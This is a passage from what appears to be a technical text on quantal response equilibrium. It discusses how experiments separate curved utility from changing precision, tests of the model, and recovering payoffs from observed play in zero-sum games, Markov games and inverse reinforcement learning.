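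Grace has square-root utility (r = 0.5) and a constant λ of 2.5. She chooses between a ticket that wins $4 with probability 0.6 and one that wins $4 with probability 0.4. The difference in expected utility is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so her log-odds of choosing the better ticket are 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. If the prize rises to $16, its utility doubles and her log-odds rise to 2. Frank has linear utility, and his λ falls from 1.25 per dollar to 0.625 when the prize quadruples. His log-odds are 0.2 × 4 × 1.25 = 1 for the $4 prize and 0.2 × 16 × 0.625 = 2 for the $16 prize. If Frank's λ always varies inversely with the square root of the prize, we can't distinguish him from Grace by their choices between such tickets, whatever the prize.

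Changing the ratio of the prizes does tell Frank and Grace apart. Suppose each chooses between a ticket with a 40 percent chance of $16 and one with an 80 percent chance of $4. Both tickets give Grace an expected utility of 1.6, so she picks each half the time. Frank's expected payoffs are $6.40 and $3.20, so he picks the first ticket more than half the time at any positive λ.

Column's choices in the fourfold experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber are of the first kind, because Column wins the same prize with either action. Column's λ fell from 4.0 to 1.09 per dime when this prize rose from 1 dime to 4. Curved utility could explain the whole fall only if r were about 0.06, which would make winning 4 dimes worth less than 10 percent more than winning 1. We need evidence from choices between unequal prizes to find out whether r is anywhere near that low.

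### A game with safe and risky actions

Goeree and colleagues designed a game to produce such evidence. Payoffs are in cents, with Row's listed first. Up and Left are the safe choices, while Down and Right can pay either a lot or almost nothing.

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If utility is linear, Column can't play Left more than half the time in a quantal response equilibrium. If Column did, Row would earn more on average from Down than from Up, and so would play Up less than half the time. But then Column would earn more from Right than from Left, and so would play Left less than half the time, a contradiction. This result requires only that each player choose the better of two actions more than half the time, so it holds for any positive λ, even if the two players have different λs or λ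 changes with the stakes.

In the experiment, 68 subjects played the game for 10 rounds each. Column chose Left 65 percent of the time overall, and more than half the time in all six sessions. Row chose Up 47 percent of the time, which made Right worth about 20 cents more than Left on average. A fall in λ could have raised Left's frequency toward a half, but not above it. Curved utility can explain the result, because Left has the higher expected utility when r = 0.56, the value Goeree and colleagues estimated from this game.

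They found almost the same r in two other sets of games, including McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's. They report 1 − r, which they call the coefficient of risk aversion. In the table, λ is the inverse of their error parameter and measures precision per unit of utility, with utility scaled so that the best and worst outcomes differ by one unit.

| Games | r | Standard error of r | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
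| Ochs's three games | 0.58 | 0.06 | 100 |
| Safe and risky actions | 0.56 | 0.07 | 6.7 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games | 0.57 | 0.02 | 24 |

The exponent r has no unit, so researchers can compare it directly across experiments. The estimates of λ differ by a factor of 15, which Goeree and colleagues attribute to differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures. They had difficulty making the payoff measures comparable because Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets.

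### One curve for all four games

The logit QRE fits McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games far better with one r and one λ for all the games than with linear utility and a separate λ for each game. The log-likelihoods below cover all 4,800 plays.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | −6654 |
| Logit QRE, linear utility, separate λ for each game | 4 | −6187 |
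| Noisy Nash, separate share for each game | 4 | −6051 |
| Logit QRE, curved utility, one λ | 2 | −5929 |
| Observed frequencies | 8 | −5911 |

Curvature improves the fit partly because it makes Row's large prize less attractive. In Game A, 9 dimes are worth only 3.5 times as much as 1 dime when r is 0.57. The predictions below use the estimates for the four games and set the utility of winning 36 dimes to one.

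| Game | Up, observed | Up, predicted | Left, observed | Left, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643 | 0.661 | 0.241 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.630 | 0.582 | 0.244 | 0.246 |
| C | 0.594 | 0.587 | 0.257 | 0.234 |
| D | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.328 | 0.352 |

Goeree and colleagues emphasize that the predictions for B and C are nearly identical, although Row's prizes are four times as large in C. They conclude that the lack of a stakes effect is no longer a puzzle. However, the model also predicts that the share of Up choices will fall by 8 percentage points from A to B, and the observed fall was about one point.

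Game A's results alone let us estimate the curvature of utility from the ratio of prizes, but not how λ changes with payoff scale. Column wins 1 dime with either action, so Column's choices give a λ of 4.0 if we count winning a dime as one unit of utility. If Row has the same λ, Row's choices imply that winning 9 dimes is worth about 3.8 units, which makes r about 0.60. In Game C, every prize is four times as large. With a constant λ per unit of utility, Row should play Up 57 percent of the time and Column should play Left 22 percent of the time. If λ instead falls just enough to offset the higher utilities, these frequencies should stay at their Game A values of 64 and 24 percent. The observed frequencies in Game C were 59 and 26 percent, and the two predictions fit them about equally well, each with a log-likelihood of about −1501.

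Game B does separate the two explanations. Only Column's prizes grow from A to B. With curved utility and a constant λ, the same calculation predicts that Up will fall to 57 percent. If Column's λ instead falls to offset the larger prize, Up should stay at 64 percent, which is close to the observed 63 percent. Curved utility therefore accounts well for the effect of a 9-to-1 ratio of prizes, but it only partly explains why raising the stakes had so little effect. With r = 0.57, quadrupling Column's prize should have lowered Column's λ per dime by 45 percent, but it fell by 73 percent.

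The estimate of r may also reflect something other than risk aversion. Ochs paid subjects in lottery tickets for a fixed cash prize. Expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning such a prize, however curved the utility of money is, so r should have been 1, but it was 0.58. Goeree and colleagues infer that the tickets failed to make subjects risk neutral. Subjects may instead underweight a large number in a payoff table for some other reason, and r reflects this. A model with linear utility and distorted probabilities fits Ochs's data about as well (a log-likelihood of −2075, compared with −2072), but it requires people to underweight small probabilities, while other research finds that they overweight them.

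Choices with no opponent give better evidence of curved utility. The subjects who played the safe and risky game also made ten choices between a safe lottery that paid 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that paid 370 or 10, with stated probabilities. A person with linear utility who made no errors would choose the safe lottery four times. Subjects chose it 5.4 times on average, and the r estimated from their choices was 0.69. This is less curvature than the games suggest, but the subjects were still clearly averse to risk.

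### Error distributions that can fit anything

All these estimates assume logit errors. Without some restriction on the errors, we can't infer anything about utility from one game's results, because Haile and colleagues proved that a QRE can then reproduce any pattern of play in which every action has positive probability.

Their proof for two actions constructs the errors directly. In Game A, Left paid Column 0.286 dimes less than Right on average, and Column chose Left 24.1 percent of the time. Let Left's error be +0.4 with probability 0.241 and −0.127 otherwise, and let Right's error be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Both errors average zero. When Left's error is +0.4, Left appears 0.114 dimes better than Right before Right's error is added, and Right's error is too small to reverse this. When Left's error is −0.127, Left always appears worse. Column therefore chooses Left exactly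 24.1 percent of the time. To make Column choose Left 90 percent of the time instead, we only need to change Left's error to +0.4 with probability 0.9 and −3.6 with probability 0.1.

These errors are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues show that errors with the same distribution also work if they are correlated. Choosing Row's errors in the same way makes the observed frequencies a QRE, because each player then responds to the other's actual play.

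Behaviour can't rule out any payoffs if all payoffs can produce it. An observer who saw Column choose Left 24.1 percent of the time and allowed errors of this kind couldn't even tell which action paid more. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, in which the data at least narrow down the possibilities. Under the logit rule, an observer can still learn the product of λ and the payoff difference.

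Comparing several games helps only if the errors assumed in one game restrict those assumed in another. Otherwise a researcher could choose new errors for each game and fit the data from all of them. This is the argument for assuming that errors are invariant across games, even though they may grow with the stakes.

Under invariance, a player with two actions can't choose one of them less often when its advantage grows. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, extend this test to any number of actions. The expected value of the action that appears best is a convex function of the actions' expected utilities, and its slopes are the choice probabilities. Since the slope of a convex function never falls, two games must satisfy

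Σ (change in expected utility) × (change in probability) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the player's actions. For three or more games, similar inequalities must hold around every cycle of games.

Row's choices fail the two-action version between Games A and C, even with curved utility. With r = 0.57 and Column's actual play, Up's advantage in expected utility was about four times as large in C as in A, yet Row chose Up less often in C. The fitted QRE avoids this problem because it predicts that Left will become rarer in C, which would make Up less attractive. In the data, Left became slightly more common. Up's advantage in A is small and sensitive to the frequency of Left, so sampling error may explain part of the failure.

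In experiments with three-action versions of matching pennies, Melo and colleagues rejected QRE when they pooled everyone's choices but couldn't reject it for more than half of the subjects individually. Because they calculated expected payoffs in money, a subject who fails the test may have curved utility, or errors that change with the payoffs, instead of violating QRE itself.

### Tracing out the errors with an opponent's play

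Hoelzemann and colleagues assume neither linear utility nor logit errors. Their method starts by holding a player's own payoffs fixed while the opponent's vary. Let a and b be the differences in utility between Up and Down when Column plays Left and Right respectively, and let q be the probability of Left. Let F(x) be the probability that the error in favour of Down, relative to Up, is below x. Row then plays Up with probability

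p = F(b + q(a − b)).

Applying the inverse of F to both sides gives

F⁻¹(p) = b + q(a − b).

The right side is a straight line in q. Changing Column's payoffs moves q but leaves a and b the same, because Row's own payoffs don't change. Equal steps in q therefore add equal amounts to Up's advantage, even though the researcher doesn't know the utility of any prize. The researcher can learn the shape of F from how p responds to these steps.

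To calculate values on the line, the researcher has to know F⁻¹ at two probabilities. Suppose F⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and F⁻¹(0.8) = 1. In invented data, Row plays Up 50 percent of the time when q is 0.3 and 80 percent when q is 0.5. Up's advantage then grows by 1 whenever q rises by 0.2, which gives the second column of the table.

| Left (q) | Up's advantage | Up, observed | Up under the logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
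| 0.1 | −1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 70% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 90% | 94% |

The logit rule, scaled to match the two known points, does not fit at 0.4 and 0.7. Row responds more than the rule predicts to a small advantage and less to a large one, so Row's errors must be small more often, and very large more often, than logit errors. The researcher can then repeat the procedure with different payoffs for Row. If Row's behaviour fits a QRE and invariance holds, the second F must match the first. Hoelzemann and colleagues base their test on this comparison.

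The two known points are normalizations. If we set F⁻¹(0.8) to 2 instead of 1, every advantage in the table and every error doubles, but the frequencies stay the same. Hoelzemann and colleagues show that the researcher can avoid assuming this second point by setting one utility difference to 1. In the example, b is −1.5. If we choose the unit so that b is −1, all the advantages shrink by a third and F⁻¹(0.8) becomes 0.67. We then know the size of the errors only relative to what Row loses by playing Up when Column plays Right.

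Researchers don't have to assume the first point, which sets the median error to zero. In some games a player's two actions are mirror images, with the same prizes in opposite columns. If the opponent plays each action half the time, neither of the player's actions has an advantage, so researchers can measure any remaining preference for one of them as bias.

This design can also separate curved utility from a changing λ if the researcher varies only one prize. If only Row's prize for Up and Left changes, curvature affects how a grows with that prize but doesn't affect b, while a fall in λ reduces Row's response to both. The researcher can compare λb across games to find the change in λ, and use the ratio of a to b to find the curvature. Hoelzemann and colleagues assume in their main analysis that errors don't depend on payoffs, but an extension lets them depend on the player's own payoffs.

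McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data can't support this calculation for Row. Games A and B give Row the same prizes, but Column played Left 24.1 percent of the time in one and 24.4 percent in the other, so the two points are too close together to draw a line through them.

### Testing beliefs without knowing λ or utility

The straight line also requires Row to know how often Column plays Left. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, test this by assuming that the error distribution is known while leaving utility free. With logit errors, Row's log-odds are λ[b + B(a − b)], where B is the probability of Left that Row expects. Take three games in which Row's payoffs are the same and Column's differ, and write L₁, L₂ and L₃ for Row's log-odds. Then

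(L₃ − L₁)/(L₂ − L₁) = (B₃ − B₁)/(B₂ − B₁).

Precision and utility both cancel, so only beliefs remain on the right-hand side. If Row's beliefs are correct, replacing them with Column's actual frequencies should give the same ratio.

Aguirregabiria and Xie applied their approach to a matching pennies experiment by Goeree and Holt and found that players predicted their opponents' behaviour correctly. The evidence is limited because only 25 people in each role played each game, and they played it only once.

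They also show how to drop the assumption about errors by adding a known payment to one action, much like Erin's bonus. The payment varies at random and only the player who gets it knows its size. The opponent therefore can't react to it, so there is no need to correct for changes in the opponent's play. The payment also fixes the unit. In their example it is extra points towards a student's grade, so the errors would be measured in grade points.

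### What the Vienna experiment found

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Vienna in December 2022, with 50 people in each role. Each role had one prize that varied from €10 to €48 in steps of €2. The other winning prize was €16, and the loser got €8. The computer paired participants at random for 200 games. Each participant was paid for one game and earned about €19 on average, including €5 for attending.

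The table shows how the results depend on the researchers' assumptions. The test statistic pools all participants' choices, and a value above about 12.6 rejects QRE at the 5 percent level. The last column gives the share of participants whose own choices were inconsistent with quantal response at that level.

| Utility | Errors | Test statistic | Participants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logit | 246 | 70% |
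| Estimated | Logit | 182 | About 50% |
| Linear | Estimated | 95 | About 50% |
| Estimated | Estimated | 94 | 30% |

QRE fails in the pooled data under every set of assumptions, although the test can detect small misfits with 10,000 choices per role. Estimating the errors brings the model more than 90 percent of the way from random guessing to the best achievable fit.

More flexible models are easier to fit, so rejections were likely to fall somewhat. But in simulations with 200 choices per person, the flexible test still rejected at least 94 percent of players who responded to a mistaken belief about their opponent. It wrongly rejected between 8 and 13 percent of players who fit the model. The 30 percent of participants it still rejected is well above that, so some of them probably departed from quantal response.

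The pooled results also cast doubt on the curvature estimated from earlier games. With logit errors, allowing curved utility lowers the test statistic by 64. When the error distribution is estimated freely, it lowers the statistic by only 1, and the estimated utility is close to a straight line up to about €40. With r = 0.57, a prize of €40 would be worth only 2.2 times as much as one of €10. Some of the risk aversion that Goeree and colleagues found may therefore have compensated for the wrong error distribution. In the Vienna data, the freely estimated distribution also combines people with different levels of precision, which a single λ can't represent.

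Errors with a median of zero can't explain why Column preferred Left in the safe and risky game, since the proof above also applies to them. A bias towards one action could explain it, and the Vienna participants had such a bias towards the top of the screen. Both safe actions come first in the payoff table of the earlier game, so a similar bias would look like caution. But the same subjects also leaned towards safe lotteries, so the order of the actions is probably not the whole explanation.

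## Recovering unknown payoffs in zero-sum games when precision is unknown

In the experiments discussed so far, the researchers chose the money payoffs. Someone who watches a market or a conflict from outside usually sees only what the players do, and inverse game theory tries to recover the payoffs from this observed play. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this requires solving linear equations, which give the payoffs only as multiples of the temperature, τ = 1/λ.

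### From play to linear equations

A thief robs either a bank or a museum. A guard watches the bank, watches the museum or patrols between them. A guard who watches a building always stops a robbery there, and a patrol stops 60 percent of robberies at either building. A successful robbery is worth θ₁ to the thief at the bank and θ₂ at the museum, and the guard loses the same amount. The table gives the thief's expected gain.

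| | Watch bank | Watch museum | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rob bank** | 0 | θ₁ | 0.4θ₁ |
| **Rob museum** | θ₂ | 0 | 0.4θ₂ |

An observer knows these rules but not θ₁ or θ₂, so each payoff is a known multiple of an unknown weight. In larger games, each payoff can be a sum of several such terms, and researchers call the known multipliers features. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a game with ten actions for each player has 100 payoffs, but a single equilibrium provides only 18 independent log-odds.

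Suppose that over unlimited play the thief robs the bank 55 percent of the time. The guard watches the bank 45.62 percent of the time, watches the museum 19.12 percent and patrols 35.26 percent. Robbing the bank then pays the thief (0.1912 + 0.4 × 0.3526)θ₁ = 0.332θ₁ on average, and robbing the museum pays 0.597θ₂. The thief's log-odds of choosing the bank are 0.201. Under the logit rule these equal the difference in expected payoff divided by τ, so

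0.332θ₁ − 0.597θ₂ = 0.201τ.

The guard loses 0.45θ₂ on average by watching the bank, 0.55θ₁ by watching the museum and 0.22θ₁ + 0.18θ₂ by patrolling. If we take watching the bank as the reference action, the log-odds of the other two give

−0.55θ₁ + 0.45θ₂ = −0.870τ (museum),

−0.22θ₁ + 0.27θ₂ = −0.258τ (patrol).

In matrix form, the three equations are Xθ = τy, where X holds the numbers on the left and y holds the log-odds. A game with m actions for one player and n for the other gives m + n − 2 equations. They are linear because the observer plugs in each player's actual frequencies, as in Bajari and Hortaçsu's shortcut. The thief's and the guard's equations share the same two weights because the game is assumed to be zero-sum. Without this assumption, the guard would have separate weights, and the observer could learn nothing about them from the thief's choices.

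Papers in this field usually describe the logit rule as entropy regularization. Each player maximizes expected payoff plus τ times the entropy, or randomness, of their own mixed strategy. With two actions, if the first has an expected payoff D higher than the second, the optimal probability p of playing the first satisfies D = τ ln[p/(1 − p)], which is the logit rule.

### When the observer knows the precision

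In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) solve these equations for an observer who already knows λ (η in their paper). They prove that the equilibrium determines the d weights uniquely if and only if X has rank d, which means that any change in the weights would alter the left side of at least one equation. The thief's game meets this condition. The condition would fail if we added a third weight for the thrill of attempting any robbery, because the thrill would raise every payoff equally and cancel out of every difference.

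With real data, the observer replaces the true frequencies with sample frequencies and finds the weights that come closest to satisfying all the equations, by least squares. Liao and colleagues prove that with N observed plays, the squared error summed over the whole payoff matrix is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

[m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)]/N.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays. In simulations of a game where one player had four actions and the other had six, with two features and λ = 0.5, the error fell at about this rate as N rose from 1,000 to a million.

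They also simulated a game with six features in which X did not have full rank. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium they implied converged to the true equilibrium. An observer can therefore predict play in the same game without knowing the payoffs. This might not work if the rules changed, since payoffs that imply the same play in one game can imply different play in another.

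The recovered payoffs are correct only if the assumed λ is correct. In the thief's game, the three equations give θ₁/τ = 2.4 and θ₂/τ = 1. If the true λ is 0.2, then τ is 5 and the weights are 12 and 5. An observer who wrongly assumed a λ of 0.4 would get 6 and 2.5, and more data would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. Liao and colleagues suggest applications to pricing, cybersecurity and freight transport, but it is hard to see how an observer in any of these fields would know λ before knowing the payoffs.

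### When the observer knows the length of the weights

Virk and colleagues drop the assumption that λ is known. Since θ and τ fit the equations exactly as well as kθ and kτ, they assume instead that the observer knows the length of the weight vector, C, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate each player's action frequencies.
2. Use them to build X and y.
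3. Solve Xv = y by least squares, which gives an estimate v of θ/τ.
4. Divide C by the length of v to get τ, then multiply v by τ to get θ.

In the thief's game, v is (2.4, 1) and its length is √(2.4² + 1²) = 2.6. The table shows the last step for three values of C.

| Assumed C | τ | λ | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 2.6 | 0.923 | 0.385 |
| 13 | 5 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 26 | 10 | 0.1 | 24 | 10 |

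Virk and colleagues prove that a known C makes θ and τ unique if and only if X has rank d and the players do not all choose uniformly at random. Full rank makes v unique, and v is zero only if every log-odds is zero. Otherwise, τ is the only multiplier that gives v length C. If play is uniform and X has full rank, the equations force every weight to be zero, which contradicts the assumption that θ has length C.

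If X lacks full rank, knowing C isn't enough to determine τ. Suppose the observer saw how often the guard chose each action but had an equation only for the thief. With C = 13, the weights could be 12 and 5 with a τ of 5, or 13 and 0 with a τ of about 21.5. For such cases, Virk and colleagues construct a set that, with high probability, contains all the possible pairs of weights and temperatures. They have to assume an upper limit on τ to do this.

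The data determine only v, although the paper presents the method as jointly recovering payoffs and rationality. The temperature τ is calculated by dividing C, the assumed length of θ, by the length of v, so a wrong C rescales τ but leaves the direction of θ unchanged. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a true C of 5 and a true τ of 2, varying the assumed C from a tenth of its true value to ten times that value. Over this range, the estimated τ would run from about 0.2 to 20, with every estimate fitting the same behaviour equally well.

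They set C to 1 "without loss of generality", which is true mathematically, but not if we want to interpret τ as a measure of rationality in dollars or any other outside unit.

It is also unclear how an observer would learn C, since it would be odd to know that θ₁² + θ₂² = 169 without knowing either weight. An observer could more plausibly know one of the weights. If the bank's owners report that a robbery would cost $12,000, and the thief values the money at face value, then τ is 12/2.4 = 5 in thousands of dollars. The museum's art is therefore worth $5,000 to the thief, and no assumption about length is needed.

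### What the simulations compare

Virk and colleagues tested their method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, a weight vector of length 1 and a τ of 2. They compared it with the method that assumes a known temperature, using 50 trials of 10,000 plays each. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors.

| What the observer assumes | Average error | Error from the wrong scale alone |
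|---|---|---|
| C = 1 (correct) | 0.124 | 0 |
| τ = 2 (correct) | 0.140 | 0 |
| τ = 1 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| τ = 4 | 1.045 | 1 |

The last column follows from the equations. An observer who assumes a temperature t multiplies v by t instead of by 2, so even with perfect data the estimate is (t/2)θ. Since θ has length 1, the estimate is off by |t/2 − 1|. Sampling error accounts for the small remainder. Adding it to the scale error as though the two were at right angles gives about 0.51 and 1.04 for assumed temperatures of 1 and 4, very close to the reported errors.

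Virk and colleagues emphasize that their method does about as well as one given the true temperature, but their method is given the true length, which the other is not. Each observer in the first two rows starts with one correct number that fixes the scale. If the observer in the first row had assumed a C of 0.5 or 2, the errors would have been about 0.5 and 1 as well.

The first row has the smaller error because C is known. Sampling noise shifts the estimated weight vector in all five dimensions, and fixing its length removes the noise that makes it too long or too short. If the noise is equally large in every direction, this should remove about a fifth of the average squared error. The reported means and standard deviations imply a 19 percent reduction.

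The simulations support the claims about statistical accuracy. Virk and colleagues prove that when C is correct, the errors in θ and τ shrink in proportion to 1/√N. On a log-log plot, this rate is a line with a slope of −0.5, and the simulated slopes were −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for τ.

How much data an observer needs depends on how noisy the players are. Suppose the observer in the thief's game knows that C is 13 and estimates the length of v to within 0.1. If the true length is 2.6, the estimate of τ will lie between 4.8 and 5.2. If the players are ten times as noisy, the true length is 0.26, and the estimate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 when the true τ is 50. Very precise players cause the same problem as Erin's $20 bonus, because their worst actions may never appear in the data. The proof therefore assumes a minimum probability for every action.

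### Games that move between states

Both papers extend their methods to Markov games, in which the players' actions affect what game they play next. For example, a thief who robs the bank today may face a better-guarded bank tomorrow. The value of a pair of actions, Q, is the immediate reward plus a discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state, which includes the entropy terms.

The logit equations hold in every state, with Q in place of the payoff. If Q is a weighted sum of known features with the same weights in all states, the observer can solve the equations from all states together. This makes the rank condition easier to satisfy, because weights that cancel out in one state may not cancel out in another. The observer then recovers the immediate rewards by subtracting the discounted future value from Q.

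Accounting for future rewards does not identify the scale. If we multiply all the rewards and τ by k, the entropy terms, every future value and every Q also grow by a factor of k, so Q/τ stays the same in every state. Virk and colleagues again assume a known length, this time for the vector of weights that produces Q.

In their simulations, with eight states and five actions per player, the errors in the weights, the temperature and the rewards all shrank at close to the predicted rate. Using the same data to estimate how actions lead to new states, instead of knowing this in advance, made little difference. However, they drew the same number of plays in every state. In real play, some states may be rare, leaving an observer with little data on them.

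Liao and colleagues, who also take λ as known, got less even results in a game with four states and six steps. When they raised the sample size from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in the predicted equilibrium fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected at a 1/√N rate, while the error in the rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7. They conclude that their method is consistent and efficient, but at these sample sizes the evidence is much better for predicted play than for the rewards.

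### Players with different temperatures

The equations above use one τ for both players. If the thief has temperature τ₁ and the guard has τ₂, there are two sets of equations:

X₁θ = τ₁y₁ and X₂θ = τ₂y₂.

Multiplying θ, τ₁ and τ₂ by k still leaves play unchanged, but k must now be the same for both players because both face the same payoffs. Play can therefore reveal the ratio of τ₂ to τ₁, but not either temperature.

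In the thief's game, suppose τ₁ is 10 and τ₂ is 5, so the thief is half as precise as the guard, and the weights are still 12 and 5. In equilibrium, the thief robs the bank 52.92 percent of the time. The guard watches the bank 44.49 percent of the time, watches the museum 20.00 percent and patrols 35.51 percent. The guard's two equations determine both weights as multiples of τ₂, giving (2.4, 1) as before. With these weights, a thief with the guard's temperature would have log-odds of 0.234 in favour of the bank. The thief's actual log-odds are 0.117, half as large, so τ₁ must be twice τ₂.

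This takes one more equation than before, because the ratio is also unknown. Without the patrol, the game would have only two equations for two weights and a ratio, so many ratios would fit. A patrol that stopped exactly half of all robberies wouldn't help. Its expected loss would always lie midway between those of the guard's other two actions, so its equation would repeat the information in the museum equation.

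More generally, if two different ratios fit the same play, subtracting one solution from the other gives a change in the weights, v, for which X₁v = 0 and X₂v is a nonzero multiple of y₂. The data therefore identify the ratio as long as y₂ is not zero and no such v exists. Larger games often provide more equations than needed. In the simulated games with ten actions and five features, each player provides nine equations, which would usually be enough to find the direction of the weights from that player's choices alone.

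Assuming a common τ when the temperatures differ can distort the direction of θ as well as its length. Fitting all three equations to the unequal players' choices with a single τ gives a v of about (2.76, 1.39), which makes the museum appear to be worth 50 percent as much as the bank, when the true figure is 42 percent. With C correctly set to 13, the estimated τ is 4.2, lower than either player's actual temperature. The mistake would be hard to notice, because the fitted equations miss the observed log-odds by at most 0.034. An observer would need more than 4,000 plays just to reduce the standard error of the patrol's log-odds to that size.

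The estimated ratio compares the players' precision only because the zero-sum assumption sets their payoff scales equal. This requires the guard to lose as much utility as the thief gains, not just as much money. If each dollar matters half as much to the guard as to the thief, the guard will behave like someone who values money as the thief does but has twice the temperature.

### Methods that fix precision in advance

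Many applications avoid the problem by choosing λ beforehand. The simplest choice is the normalization λ = 1, which makes the weights absorb the players' precision. In the thief's game, the weights would be 2.4 and 1.

In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) recovered payoffs from human play in games with two actions per player. The data came from laboratory experiments by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, with 12 games and 108 sessions of 200 rounds. Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs, estimated it from the players' choices and compared the estimate with the true value. The games aren't zero-sum, but the seven known payoffs provide a unit for measuring the hidden one.

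Row and Column's original game shows what the choice of λ does here. Suppose we don't know Row's prize for Up and Left, x, but know the other payoffs. At the equilibrium frequencies of 0.590 for Up and 0.455 for Left, Row's log-odds are 0.365, so

0.455x − 0.545 = 0.365/λ.

| Assumed λ | Estimated x |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 1.20 |

A wrong λ no longer rescales the whole estimate of x. It affects only a correction, inversely proportional to λ, that is added to 1.20, the value that would make Row indifferent. Since Row plays Up more than half the time, x must exceed 1.20 at any λ. If both players have the same λ, we can estimate it from Column's choices. Column's log-odds of Left are about −0.18, and Left's known disadvantage is 0.18, so λ is about 1.

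Noti instead used a λ of 1.05, the value that best fitted the same experiments when all the payoffs were visible. An observer who didn't know a payoff would have to take λ from other games. With λ at 1.05, the root mean square error of the QRE estimates was 2.82 for payoffs between 0 and 22, compared with 3.41 for estimates that assumed Nash equilibrium. The QRE estimates were within 3 points of the true payoff 83 percent of the time, and the Nash estimates 69 percent.

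The smallest typical error, 2.32, came from quantal regret, a method that Noti had developed with Noam Nisan. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by always taking the best single action. The method assumes that players are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with less regret, and its own λ sets how much more likely. Nisan and Noti set this λ to 3 by a rule of thumb. When Noti estimated it for each game from the other 11, the values averaged 2.64 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the method still had the smallest typical error. The narrow spread is only weak evidence that λ is stable across games, because any two estimates share ten of their 11 games.

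A wrong λ has different consequences for someone who wants to change behaviour. In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) look for costs that would lead players to a desired equilibrium. Part of their approach extends a 2018 method by Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Zico Kolter for learning the payoffs of zero-sum games. In one example, four rovers must cross a field without colliding in the middle. Each can take a straight path of length 2 or a semicircle of length 3.14 in either direction. Yu and colleagues fix the temperature, which they call λ, at 0.1 and compute tolls that lead all four rovers to go around in the same direction.

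Tolls are measured in the same units as path length, so the temperature matters. Suppose a single rover chooses between a straight path and a semicircle. For it to take the semicircle 99 percent of the time, its log-odds of doing so must be about 4.6. At a temperature of 0.1, this requires a toll of 1.60 on the straight path, which is 1.14 to offset the semicircle's extra length plus another 0.46. If the rover's temperature is really 1, the same toll produces log-odds of only 0.46, and the rover takes the semicircle 61 percent of the time. Reaching 99 percent would require a toll of 5.74.

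## The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

The Markov games in the previous section had two players. With only one, recovering payoffs from behaviour becomes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which machine learning researchers use to infer what a person, animal or machine is trying to achieve. There is no opponent, but there is a new complication, because a choice may reflect either its immediate payoff or the future it leads to. The payoff scale is as hard to recover as before.

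### Choices that affect the future

A Markov decision process describes one agent who acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Heidi has one field, which is either fertile or exhausted, and each season she plants it or rests it. Planting always leaves the field exhausted for the next season, and resting always leaves it fertile. A crop earns $6,000 on a fertile field and $1,000 on an exhausted one, and resting earns nothing. Heidi counts next season's rewards half as much as this season's, so γ is 0.5.

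The long-run value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. The best plan here is to plant when the field is fertile and rest it when it is exhausted. In thousands of dollars, a fertile field is then worth 6 plus half the value of an exhausted one, and an exhausted field is worth half as much as a fertile one, so the fertile field is worth 8 and the exhausted field 4.

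| Field | Action | Reward now | Long-run value (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | Plant | 6 | 8 |
| Fertile | Rest | 0 | 4 |
| Exhausted | Plant | 1 | 3 |
| Exhausted | Rest | 0 | 4 |

A Boltzmann-rational policy applies the logit rule to these long-run values. If Heidi's λ is 0.5 per thousand dollars, her log-odds of planting are 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2 on a fertile field and 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5 on an exhausted one. She plants a fertile field 88 percent of the time and an exhausted one 38 percent.

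### Why the scale cancels again

Optimal long-run values satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and E is the average over possible next states. If we multiply every reward by a positive k, then kQ satisfies the new equation, because k can be taken outside both the maximum and the average. The equation has only one solution, so the new long-run values are exactly k times the old ones. Dividing λ by k cancels this, as it did for one-off choices. If Heidi's crops earned twice as much and her λ were 0.25, she would plant exactly as often.

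Many IRL methods assume a maximum-entropy policy instead. This agent's reward in each state includes the entropy bonus from the previous section, weighted by the temperature τ. The agent also follows a logit rule, but its long-run values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)],

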